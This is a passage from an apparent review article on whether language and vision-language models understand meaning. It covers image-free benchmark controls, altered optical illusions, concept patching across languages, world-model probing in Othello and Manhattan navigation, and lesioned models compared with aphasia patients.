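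The small model had learned patterns linking the collection's questions to their answers. It could not have diagnosed a patient from an X-ray, since it could not take one as input. Outperforming experts on a visual test is therefore poor evidence of vision unless the test's makers have shown that passing it requires the images.

The usual way to check whether a question requires its image is to remove the image and ask the model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found this check too lenient. GPT-5.1 scored higher when they asked the original question as if the image were there than when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. When models weren't told, they often described a nonexistent image and reasoned from the description. Researchers who only ask for guesses will therefore keep some questions that a model can answer without the image.

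*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to each question with and without the image. It treats the result only as indirect evidence, because a model may give the same answer both times and still have used the image when it had one.

### Remembering instead of looking

Even a model that uses the image may only identify a familiar picture and then recall what people say about it. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Many models correctly say that the two are equal. They may have compared the circles, or recognised the illusion and recalled the well-known answer.

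*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models perceive what is in an illusion or recall the usual answer. The researchers altered 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong. In the altered Ebbinghaus picture, for example, the two circles visibly differ in size. The researchers asked each question in two opposite ways, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes, and counted an answer as right only if both replies were correct.

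GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. Perhaps it just could not see the change, so Sun and colleagues made the same change in control pictures without the parts that create the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. There GPT-5 fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. Dividing one drop by the other shows how much the illusion added:

$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} \approx 1.97$$

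The drop was almost twice as large when the picture resembled a famous illusion, so GPT-5 seems to have relied on memory. But memory of the illusion cannot explain why it also missed many of the changes in the controls.

Other models failed for other reasons. Sun and colleagues found that $R$ was below 1 for all the Qwen models, which they attribute to weak processing of the image. The smallest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same reply to both versions of a question almost half the time. For example, it answered "no" both when asked if things were the same and when asked if they were different. Because such replies contradict each other, they reveal little about the model's vision.

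An average over all the pictures would have hidden these differences, because many models scored close to 50% overall. GPT-5's score was near 50% because it was right about nearly all the originals and wrong about nearly all the altered versions.

### Finding where a failure arises

When a vision-language model labels two unequal lines as equal, the image encoder may have lost the difference, or it may have preserved the difference and the language model failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but only the second kind of failure is evidence of how the language model uses visual information.

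Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the encoder in open models often preserves enough information for such comparisons, but the language model struggles to use it without further training. That would resemble optic aphasia more than agnosia, since the information arrives but does not lead to the right words. It is hard to tell from their answers alone whether the leading commercial models have the same problem.

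A simple behavioural check is to describe the picture in text, for instance by giving the coordinates of each line's endpoints, and ask the same question. If the model now answers correctly, it knows what it means for one line to be longer than another, and the mistake arose somewhere between the picture and the language model's use of it. The check is limited because calculating a length from coordinates is arithmetic, which a model may do well without being able to judge lengths by eye.

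Image size can also affect results. Su and colleagues resized the pictures for some models and gave others the originals, and they warn that resizing can affect small details. A model may therefore fail because the image is unclear, even if it could recognise the same content in a clear image.

### What a well-controlled test would hold constant

To test whether a vision-language model can tell which of two carrots is longer, researchers could make pairs of new pictures that are identical except that the longer carrot is on the left in one and on the right in the other. They would ask the same question about both pictures. A model that always answers "left" would get half the questions right, and so would one that relies on what people usually write about carrots.

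The researchers would next ask the same questions without the pictures or any mention that they are missing. They would also replace each picture with a written description of the carrots' positions. Together, the results would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Pattern of answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right for both pictures in a pair, at chance without them | The model uses the pictures |
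| Above chance without the pictures | The wording gives the answer away |
| The same answer for both pictures, but right with descriptions | The encoder loses the difference, or the language model does not use it |
| Wrong with pictures and descriptions | The model does not understand the question or cannot make the comparison |

People should take the same test as the models under the same conditions, including the instructions and number of attempts. The researchers should choose the questions before they see any results, so that the selection does not create a gap between people and models. They should also include another comparison that people find equally hard, such as which carrot is darker. Otherwise, a low score for length might only mean that the model is bad at comparing things.

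A text-only model cannot take the test with pictures, but researchers can control its questions in a similar way. They could invent a vegetable, describe how it grows and what people use it for, and ask how it probably looks and feels. No published rating could contain the answer. Some questions should ask for ratings and others for a free description, and people who have read the same text should answer them too. The researchers could then change one detail, such as whether the vegetable grows above or below ground, and see whether the model's answers change in the same way as people's.

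## Looking for meaning inside models

A model that correctly explains what a mill is for might have a single concept of a mill, or it might have learned to use the English word "mill" and the French word "moulin" separately. Its answers could be the same in either case, so researchers examine its activations. Some check whether a model uses the same internal pattern for a concept in different languages, in computer code and in drawings. Others check whether its activations represent the situation that a text describes, such as the positions of the discs in a board game.

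### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, introduced a form of activation patching called concept patching, which tests whether a model's concepts are tied to particular languages. An example from *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how it works:

1. The researchers give the model five examples of words translated from Spanish to English, followed by "molino", the Spanish word for a mill.
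2. They record the activations at the last token of "molino", from a chosen layer onwards.
3. They do the same with other pairs of languages, such as Polish and Russian, and average the results.
4. They start a different translation, from Estonian to French, of the word "seelik", which means skirt.
5. At the last token of "seelik", they replace the model's activations with the average for "mill".
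6. They let the model finish the translation.

Without step 5, a good model answers "jupe", the French word for skirt. If it answers "moulin" instead, the copied activations must have supplied the concept of a mill, while the rest of the prompt supplied the language. Since none of the copied activations came from a French prompt, they could have this effect only if the model uses roughly the same pattern for mills in all these languages.

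The method grew out of a simpler experiment with Llama 2, an open model with 32 layers. Dumas and colleagues had it translate "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activations at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

| Layer copied | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
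| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Llama 2 therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a 2026 study of models that switch language by mistake, likewise found one process that maintains the language and another that represents the meaning.

This order does not prove that the concept is independent of the language, because Llama 2 could have settled on Italian and then used a specifically Italian concept of a book. Averaging the patterns for a book in different languages helps to rule this out, because the average would be useless if the patterns had little in common. Using the average improved the translations, and the model could even write a definition of the averaged concept. Dumas and colleagues found much the same in six other models.

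Körner and colleagues studied when shared concepts appear during training. They used 256 pairs of nouns to test 26 copies of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. For most language pairs, even early in training, the model was at least as accurate with patched concepts as when translating the same words normally. Wrong answers were often close in meaning, such as "dress" for "skirt". The model seems to acquire a rough shared concept before it can reliably find the right word.

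Native speakers checked the answers and found that some apparent improvements did not reflect better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally translated it into English as "avocado", but after patching it gave the expected answer, "attorney". Other languages use different words for lawyers and avocados, so averaging removes the ambiguity. This result fits the view that the average represents a concept and not a word.

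### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's early layers convert text in different languages, code, images or sounds into a shared set of representations, its middle layers process these, and its last layers convert the result into the required form. They named the hypothesis after a region of the human brain that may combine different kinds of knowledge and that semantic dementia damages.

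If so, inputs with the same meaning should produce similar activations in the middle layers. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for an input $x$, such as an English sentence. The hypothesis predicts that

$$\text{sim}(h(x), h(y)) > \text{sim}(h(x), h(u))$$

where $y$ has the same meaning in another form, such as a Chinese translation, $u$ is an unrelated input in that other form, and "sim" is cosine similarity. The comparison with $u$ is necessary because even unrelated inputs can produce quite similar activations.

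The prediction held for translated sentences, pictures and their captions, sounds and their labels, and sums. The activations for "5+3", for example, were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different answer, although the two expressions share no numbers.

Shared words can make this test too easy. Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas stating who sold what to whom. Because a sentence and its formula contain the same names, even a system that ignored meaning would rate them as similar. The researchers therefore swapped the names in the formula, making Evelyn the seller without changing which words appeared. In most of the models, the sentence was still closer to the correct formula than to the swapped one. An older model, BLOOM, did little better than chance.

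They also changed the models' activations to check that the models used them. When a model had written "4=1+" and was about to write "3", they added the difference between its activations for the English words "two" and "three". In up to about 90% of cases, the model wrote "2" and then "+1", giving "4=1+2+1". Merely making the model more likely to say "two" would not explain why it then corrected the sum.

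Cosine similarity on its own is weaker evidence. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models that take sound as well as text. They compared recordings, such as an angry voice, with descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". Whether the recording matched the description accounted for less than 10% of the variation in similarity, and less than 2% for emotions. Many neurons respond strongly to every input, which hides any smaller resemblance.

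The resemblance was much clearer when Lin and colleagues looked only at the neurons most specific to each label. Changing these neurons using patterns from text also changed how the models described audio recordings. It could make one model describe every silent recording as "happy", when it normally described 20% of them that way. These interventions worked significantly better than changing random neurons for 35 of 48 labels in two of the models, but for only 7 of 24 in the third. So the shared part of a representation may be small, and comparing all the activations at once is a poor way to find it.

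### How much languages share

Sharing between distant languages depends heavily on what a model learned from. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, sorted the activations for individual tokens into clusters, and then measured how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations used the same clusters. If $p_c$ is the share of the English sentence that falls in cluster $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of the Mandarin sentence, the overlap is

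$$\sum_c \min(p_c, q_c)$$

This value is 1 if the two sentences use the clusters in identical proportions and 0 if they share no clusters. As a control, the researchers shuffled the Mandarin sentences so they no longer matched the English ones.

| Model | Overlap for translations | Overlap for shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 |
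| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 |

Most of the overlap was unrelated to the meaning of the particular sentence. Without the control, GPT-2 would seem to share concepts between English and Mandarin, but the true figure is close to zero, which is unsurprising because GPT-2 learned mainly from English. The multilingual models did share something, but less than the idea of a universal hub might suggest. However, Specht and colleagues' method could easily miss sharing that involves only a small part of the activations.

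Shared representations also do not guarantee equal performance. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that when a question requires several facts, a model may answer it correctly in English but fail it in another language. A model can have a shared concept of a mill and still have trouble linking words in a rare language to that concept, or expressing the concept in that language.

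### Whether the hub is English

Many models seem to use English internally before producing words in other languages. Researchers see this with the logit lens, which applies the step that normally converts the final layer's activations into word probabilities to an intermediate layer instead. This shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 Chinese text, the next word appeared in English in most of the later layers and in Chinese only near the end.

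This might mean that Llama 3 translates everything into English, or it might be a result of how the logit lens works. The lens can only express activations as tokens in the vocabulary, and because most of Llama 3's training text was English, an abstract pattern might also be closest to an English word. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on Chinese leaned towards Chinese instead. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had similar activations for translated sentences but did not lean clearly towards any language.

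Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of English by training small models on different mixtures of five languages. A 12-layer model trained without English still developed representations shared across languages in its middle layers, so English is not necessary for sharing. But as the share of English in the training text rose, patterns specific to other languages overlapped more with those for English.

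Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They used a second network to break the model's activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness. They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features determined the language of the answer.

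The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model answered French and Chinese prompts with synonyms in the same language. But they had to make the new features six times as strong as normal, so the features they found may be only part of the mechanism. The features for largeness also had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which makes English something like the default output language. Anthropic reports that larger models share a greater proportion of their features between languages, and that the proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

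### Prose, code and drawings

All human languages have a lot in common, so a representation shared by prose and computer code would be more surprising than one shared by English and French. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a representation shared by prose and code in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical symbols and structured steps. One example is inferring that the ground is wet from "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "it rains".

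A probe trained to identify the concept in one form could often identify it in another, with an average accuracy between 33% and 60%, depending on the model. Guessing would give under 6%. But the form of the text affected the activations much more than the concept did. To separate the two, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept across all six forms and found the ten directions in which these averages differed most. These directions define a subspace, which is a tiny part of the activations because each model uses between 1,600 and 4,096 numbers per token.

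They then gave the model the same concept in two forms and copied only this subspace from one to the other. On average, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 44% to 56% when they copied everything. They conclude that the subspace carries reasoning independently of form.

The copying experiment is weak evidence for this, because copying ten random directions left about 99% of the tokens unchanged. Copying a part of the activations that the model ignores would leave every token unchanged, and so would pass the test. Removing the subspace did change the output, which suggests that the model uses it. But in four of the five models, removing the directions that distinguished the forms had a much larger effect. A more convincing experiment would copy in a different concept and check that the model then reasons with it, as concept patching does with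 mills and skirts.

Copying all the activations also worked three to four times better from English to mathematics than from English to code. Yuan and Su suggest this is because English and mathematics both state facts, while code gives a procedure. A simpler explanation could also be that they measured the next token, and what normally follows a line of Python differs from what follows a sentence or a formula.

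Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer example of one mechanism at work in very different texts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is active when the model adds 36 and 59, but also when it predicts the end time of an astronomical observation or the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The publication year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

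Models may also use the same features for words and pictures written as text. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) studied faces drawn in ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art arranges characters into a picture, so two @ signs might serve as eyes. SVG is code that describes shapes by their size and position, so an eye might be a line specifying a small black circle.

One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active for eyes in drawings made of text characters, in drawings written as code, and in descriptions in several languages. It responded to @ signs or circles only when enough of the drawing came before them to suggest a face. An @ sign on its own had no effect. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths became active at the red collar after the researchers moved the code for the real mouth.

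To see whether such features affect what a model draws, Tarng and colleagues gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Suppressing a feature associated with saying "smile" produced a frown, and suppressing it less strongly produced a straight mouth. Strengthening a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. They present these results as preliminary.

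The model reads a drawing's code in order, and seems to recognise a shape as a nose only if the earlier code makes a nose likely. In a dog drawn by a human, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose's line of code after the eyes. Someone looking at the finished picture would probably notice no difference.

### Independence from one language and from language

Shared representations are tempting evidence of non-linguistic understanding. The argument would be:

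1. A model uses the same pattern for "mill", "moulin" and "molino".
2. So the pattern is not knowledge about the words of any one language.
3. So it is knowledge about mills.

The last step does not follow, because the pattern could be what Casto and colleagues call shallow understanding. In every language, the word for a mill tends to appear near words for flour, grain and wind, and a pattern that only summarised these associations would work equally well in French and Spanish. EuroLLM also learned partly from translated texts, which directly link "mill" to "moulin" without showing what a mill is.

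Concept patching is therefore good evidence that a representation has a non-linguistic format, but not that it has non-linguistic content. The sums are also evidence of non-linguistic content, because a model that changes "4=1+3" into "4=1+2+1" is using a relation between quantities that holds whatever words people use for the numbers.

The drawings also provide some evidence about content. To turn a smile into a frown, a model has to change the coordinates of a curve in the right direction, which it could not work out from word associations alone. It could have learned how from drawing code with labels such as "mouth", in which case it learned something about the shape of faces from text. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, so this experiment cannot show what a text-only model would learn.

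### Reading a board from a list of moves

Researchers also look for meaning by giving a model a text about a simple world and checking whether its activations match that world. They have studied this most thoroughly with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips all the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a disc's colour depends on the whole game so far.

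*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "A4". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, and the model only had to predict legal next moves. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, it almost never proposed an illegal move. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

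The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained copy of the model. The researchers also changed the activations until the probe's output showed that a particular disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board, and were off by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

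Some of the edited boards could never occur in a real game, yet the model still predicted the legal moves for them. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because no list of moves in the training data could have led to them. The model must have been computing its moves from something like a board.

Simple linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly at first. More complex probes did better, but they might have been computing part of the answer themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, though they failed to tell black discs from white ones. This is a sensible way for the model to represent the board, because the same rules then apply on every turn.

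In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that the models had learned similar features of the board. So the result does not depend on one small model or on the probe's training.

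Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn the structure of something it has never observed just by predicting sequences. But a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a story leaves out most of what someone at the scene would see. The move lists also contain no information about what a disc looks like, or even that squares and discs are physical things.

There is some evidence that models do something similar with ordinary sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) used short texts about changing situations, such as liquids being poured between beakers. They could use linear probes to read the current state of the objects from the models' activations, though less reliably than in Othello, and editing the activations predictably changed what the models wrote next.

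### Maps of space and time

Unlike Othello-GPT, which was trained only on Othello moves, ordinary language models are trained on text about the whole world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

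They measured success by the share of the variation in position that the probe could predict:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true coordinate of place $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average coordinate. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. With the largest Llama 2 model, $R^2$ was about 0.91 for places around the world, and the predictions formed a recognisable world map.

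The map may overstate how much geographic information the model encodes. Suppose its activations for "Lyon" contained only the information that Lyon is French. During training, the probe could learn France's location from other French towns, and then place Lyon roughly correctly. $R^2$ could be high even if the model encoded nothing about where France is or how French towns are arranged, because most of the variation in location is between countries.

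Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. The predictions for those countries were worse, but still clearly better than chance. So the activations seem to contain some geographical information, but part of the map's accuracy comes from what the probe learned about particular regions.

### Whether the probe did the work

Researchers have to give every probe the right answers during training, and a powerful probe may memorise them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this.

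Suppose a probe has to label every word in a text as a noun, a verb or something else. Since "carrot" appears in both the training and the test text, the probe might simply memorise that "carrot" is a noun. In the control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and uses it every time the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so success shows only how well the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

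$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real task} - \text{accuracy on control task}$$

In a hypothetical example, a complex probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, while a simple probe scores 94% and 65%. The complex probe is slightly more accurate, but the simple one provides much better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 29 points rather than 5.

Some researchers object that a simple probe can miss information that is present in a complicated form, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers trained the probe to predict the wrong feature. If they use a complex probe instead, a high score may come from the probe itself.

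Control tasks also cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The activations for "carrot" might reveal how many letters the word has, even if the letter count doesn't affect what the model writes about carrots. Dumas and colleagues make the same point about similarity measures and the logit lens, which also only read activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's main results have this limitation, but the edits to Othello-GPT's board show that the model used what the probe found.

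A large enough edit can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. This is a concern with the features that Lindsey and colleagues had to strengthen sixfold. Lin and colleagues' comparison with random neurons is a useful precaution, because even the best random set made one model call 45% of the silent recordings "happy".

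### Worlds with gaps

A model can use a representation of its world and still get that world partly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, each made up of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models almost always produced legal turns. In a model trained on the shortest routes, a probe could also read the current junction correctly about 91% of the time, so by the usual standards this model had learned the map.

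Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same junction by different routes and have the same destination, they can make exactly the same onward journeys, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after either route. The model trained on the shortest routes did so for only about 10% of pairs. It also did badly on a second test, which checked whether the models could tell different places apart.

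When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the model's journeys, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets. These errors affected the model's navigation. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at about 1% of turns, its share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

A model trained on random journeys did much better, although it still accepted the same continuations for only about half the pairs. Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed both tests almost perfectly and one trained on experts' games did badly. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. Human writing is also selective, which is a reason to expect gaps in what language models learn from it.

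These results do not contradict the earlier ones, since the successful Othello-GPT learned from random games. They show that, besides reading the current state from a model's activations, researchers need to check that the model reaches the same state by different routes and makes the same predictions from it.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had the model suggest one more symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the text never named it, and the model suggested asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, a question that fits a gallbladder problem.

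The model was evidently using an unstated fact about the patient, not just continuing familiar phrases. But medical texts often mention these symptoms together with pre-eclampsia, so the features might reflect that association rather than a model of what was happening in the woman's body. Building on Vafa and colleagues' approach, researchers could test this by describing the same patient in different ways, with the facts in a different order and in everyday language, and checking whether the model treats all the descriptions as the same case.

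In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's law of gravity, and the formula differed between groups of solar systems. The model seems to have learned several rules that each worked for some orbits, instead of the one law that explains them all.

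## Damaging models to separate language from reasoning

Researchers can damage a language model much more precisely than a stroke damages a brain. They can disable a few thousand neurons, test the model, restore it and try again with different ones. Some have done this to see whether damaged models make the same mistakes as people with aphasia. Others want to know whether damage can remove a model's language but leave its reasoning intact, as happened to S.A. and a few other patients. These are separate questions, because a model could lose language without losing reasoning and still make mistakes that no patient makes.

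### Whether damaged models talk like patients

Roll and colleagues damaged five models with about 1 billion parameters each. In each experiment, they chose one layer and one of the seven tables of parameters inside it. Four belong to the attention mechanism and three to the step that processes each token separately. They then set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the numbers in that table to zero. They collected 112,426 answers from the damaged models.

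Roll and colleagues scored the answers with the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts a clinical test so that it needs no speech or pictures. The model has to write a passage of connected text, show that it understands words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Another language model then checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as wandering off topic or leaving out small grammatical words. The test's developers had compared this second model's judgements with those of human experts on 561 texts. Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of human language in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

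Damaged models showed all the kinds of symptom that the researchers compared, but in very different proportions from people. (The model figures below include some answers from undamaged models.)

| Symptom | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

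One damaged model described a scene by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. The software always picked the most probable next token, which encourages repetition and may partly explain the loops. But that doesn't obviously explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words.

Symptoms also cluster more in people than in models. Among the texts that experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human samples, but only three did in the model samples. Fifty of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model samples. Roll and colleagues state that damaged models do not have aphasia in the clinical sense. They think the human patterns reflect how the brain is organised, because otherwise damage to any system that processes language would produce them.

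In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) claim a closer match with two clinical types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang and colleagues trained copies of two models on transcripts of speech from patients with each type and identified the components that contributed most to this training. They then damaged up to 2% of the components in the original models, starting with the largest contributors.

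Damaging the Broca or Wernicke components lowered the models' scores on a text-only version of a standard clinical test more than random damage of the same size did. When asked "How are you today?", one model answered only "Yes" after damage to its Broca components, and the other answered "You are not an AI model" after damage to its Wernicke components.

These examples are suggestive, but the test scores are poor evidence of a match. They measure how severe a language problem is, so they cannot distinguish one type of aphasia from another. Clinicians diagnose aphasia when someone scores below 93.8 out of 100. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so almost any damage would have put them below the cutoff. In one of the two models, the two kinds of damage eventually lowered the score by about the same amount. Roll and colleagues agree that some damage resembles one type of aphasia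 more than another, but found that the differences between models and people were much larger than these resemblances.

### Whether they fail on the same pictures

Picture naming allows a more exact comparison because researchers can check whether patients and models misname the same pictures. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the parameters of LLaVA, a vision-language model. They left its image encoder intact, much as a stroke that causes aphasia often spares vision.

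The researchers searched 4,000 noise settings for the best match to each of 278 patients. For 97.8% of the patients, they found a setting that produced about the same number of responses as the patient in at least six of seven categories, such as correct answers and words related in meaning. Having so many settings to choose from makes a match easier to find, although the researchers checked that random combinations of the same numbers matched less well. A model might also make the same number of errors of each kind as a patient, but on different pictures.

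In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore compared patients and LLaVA on each of the 175 pictures, using data from 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by the model. They predicted that LLaVA would not match patients on certain errors that depend on sound. A person who says "mat" for "cat" has probably made a mistake while choosing or assembling sounds, and LLaVA has no such step because it outputs tokens.

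The table shows how strongly the rates for patients and the model correlated across the pictures.

| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Word similar in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword similar in sound | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Word similar in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
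| Word similar in sound only | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Nonword not similar in sound | "flimp" | 0.08 |

The first six correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. This fits the prediction. Nonwords that resemble the right word also seem to depend on sound, which Yang and colleagues had left open.

The model's errors matched the patients' less closely than "six of eight" suggests. One of the six categories is correct answers, where the correlation shows only that the same pictures, such as a stethoscope and a microscope, were hard for both. Uncommon words may be hard for any system that names things. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common error.

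None of these studies gives direct evidence about whether models understand anything. Damaged models and people with aphasia may make similar errors because of the task, and a model that understood as much as a person could still break down differently because it is built differently. More importantly, aphasia matters to the debate because it can spare other abilities, but these studies scored only language. They did not test, for example, whether the model that kept writing about the boy and the girl could still solve a number puzzle.

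### How attribution patching works

To test whether language and reasoning can fail separately, researchers first have to find the neurons that each depends on. Activation patching could do this one neuron at a time, but the models in the largest study have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of every neuron at once.

It uses a minimal pair, which is two nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers proceed as follows:

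1. They run the model on both inputs and record the activation of every neuron.
2. They calculate how much a small change in each neuron would affect the model's preference for "are" over "is".
3. For each neuron, they multiply the difference between its two activations by this sensitivity.

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for each input, and $L$ is the model's preference for "are". Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the preference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is $(2.0 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.6$. A neuron scores 0 if it detects the plural but has no effect on the verb, or if it affects the verb but responds equally to "keys" and "key".

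The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Han and colleagues used attribution patching to study 46 tasks in six models. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. One physical task was to identify whether a material such as charcoal or polished steel would absorb or reflect light. One social task was to identify how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

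For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both divided by the number selected for either. This measure gave averages of 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds.

Neither figure fits the idea of neatly separated systems. An overlap of 12.9% between two lists of 2,000 neurons means that they have 457 neurons in common, so even tasks of the same kind typically share less than a quarter of their most important neurons. Lists chosen at random would overlap by only about 0.05%, so tasks of different kinds share far more neurons than expected by chance.

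Han and colleagues then tested the model on one task while interfering with the neurons they had found with another. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons found with | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

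Interfering with the reasoning neurons also lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. Language and reasoning therefore show a double dissociation. Differences in task difficulty are unlikely to explain it, because the models were about equally accurate on all four kinds of task before the interference. The evidence for a separate social system is weaker, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant.

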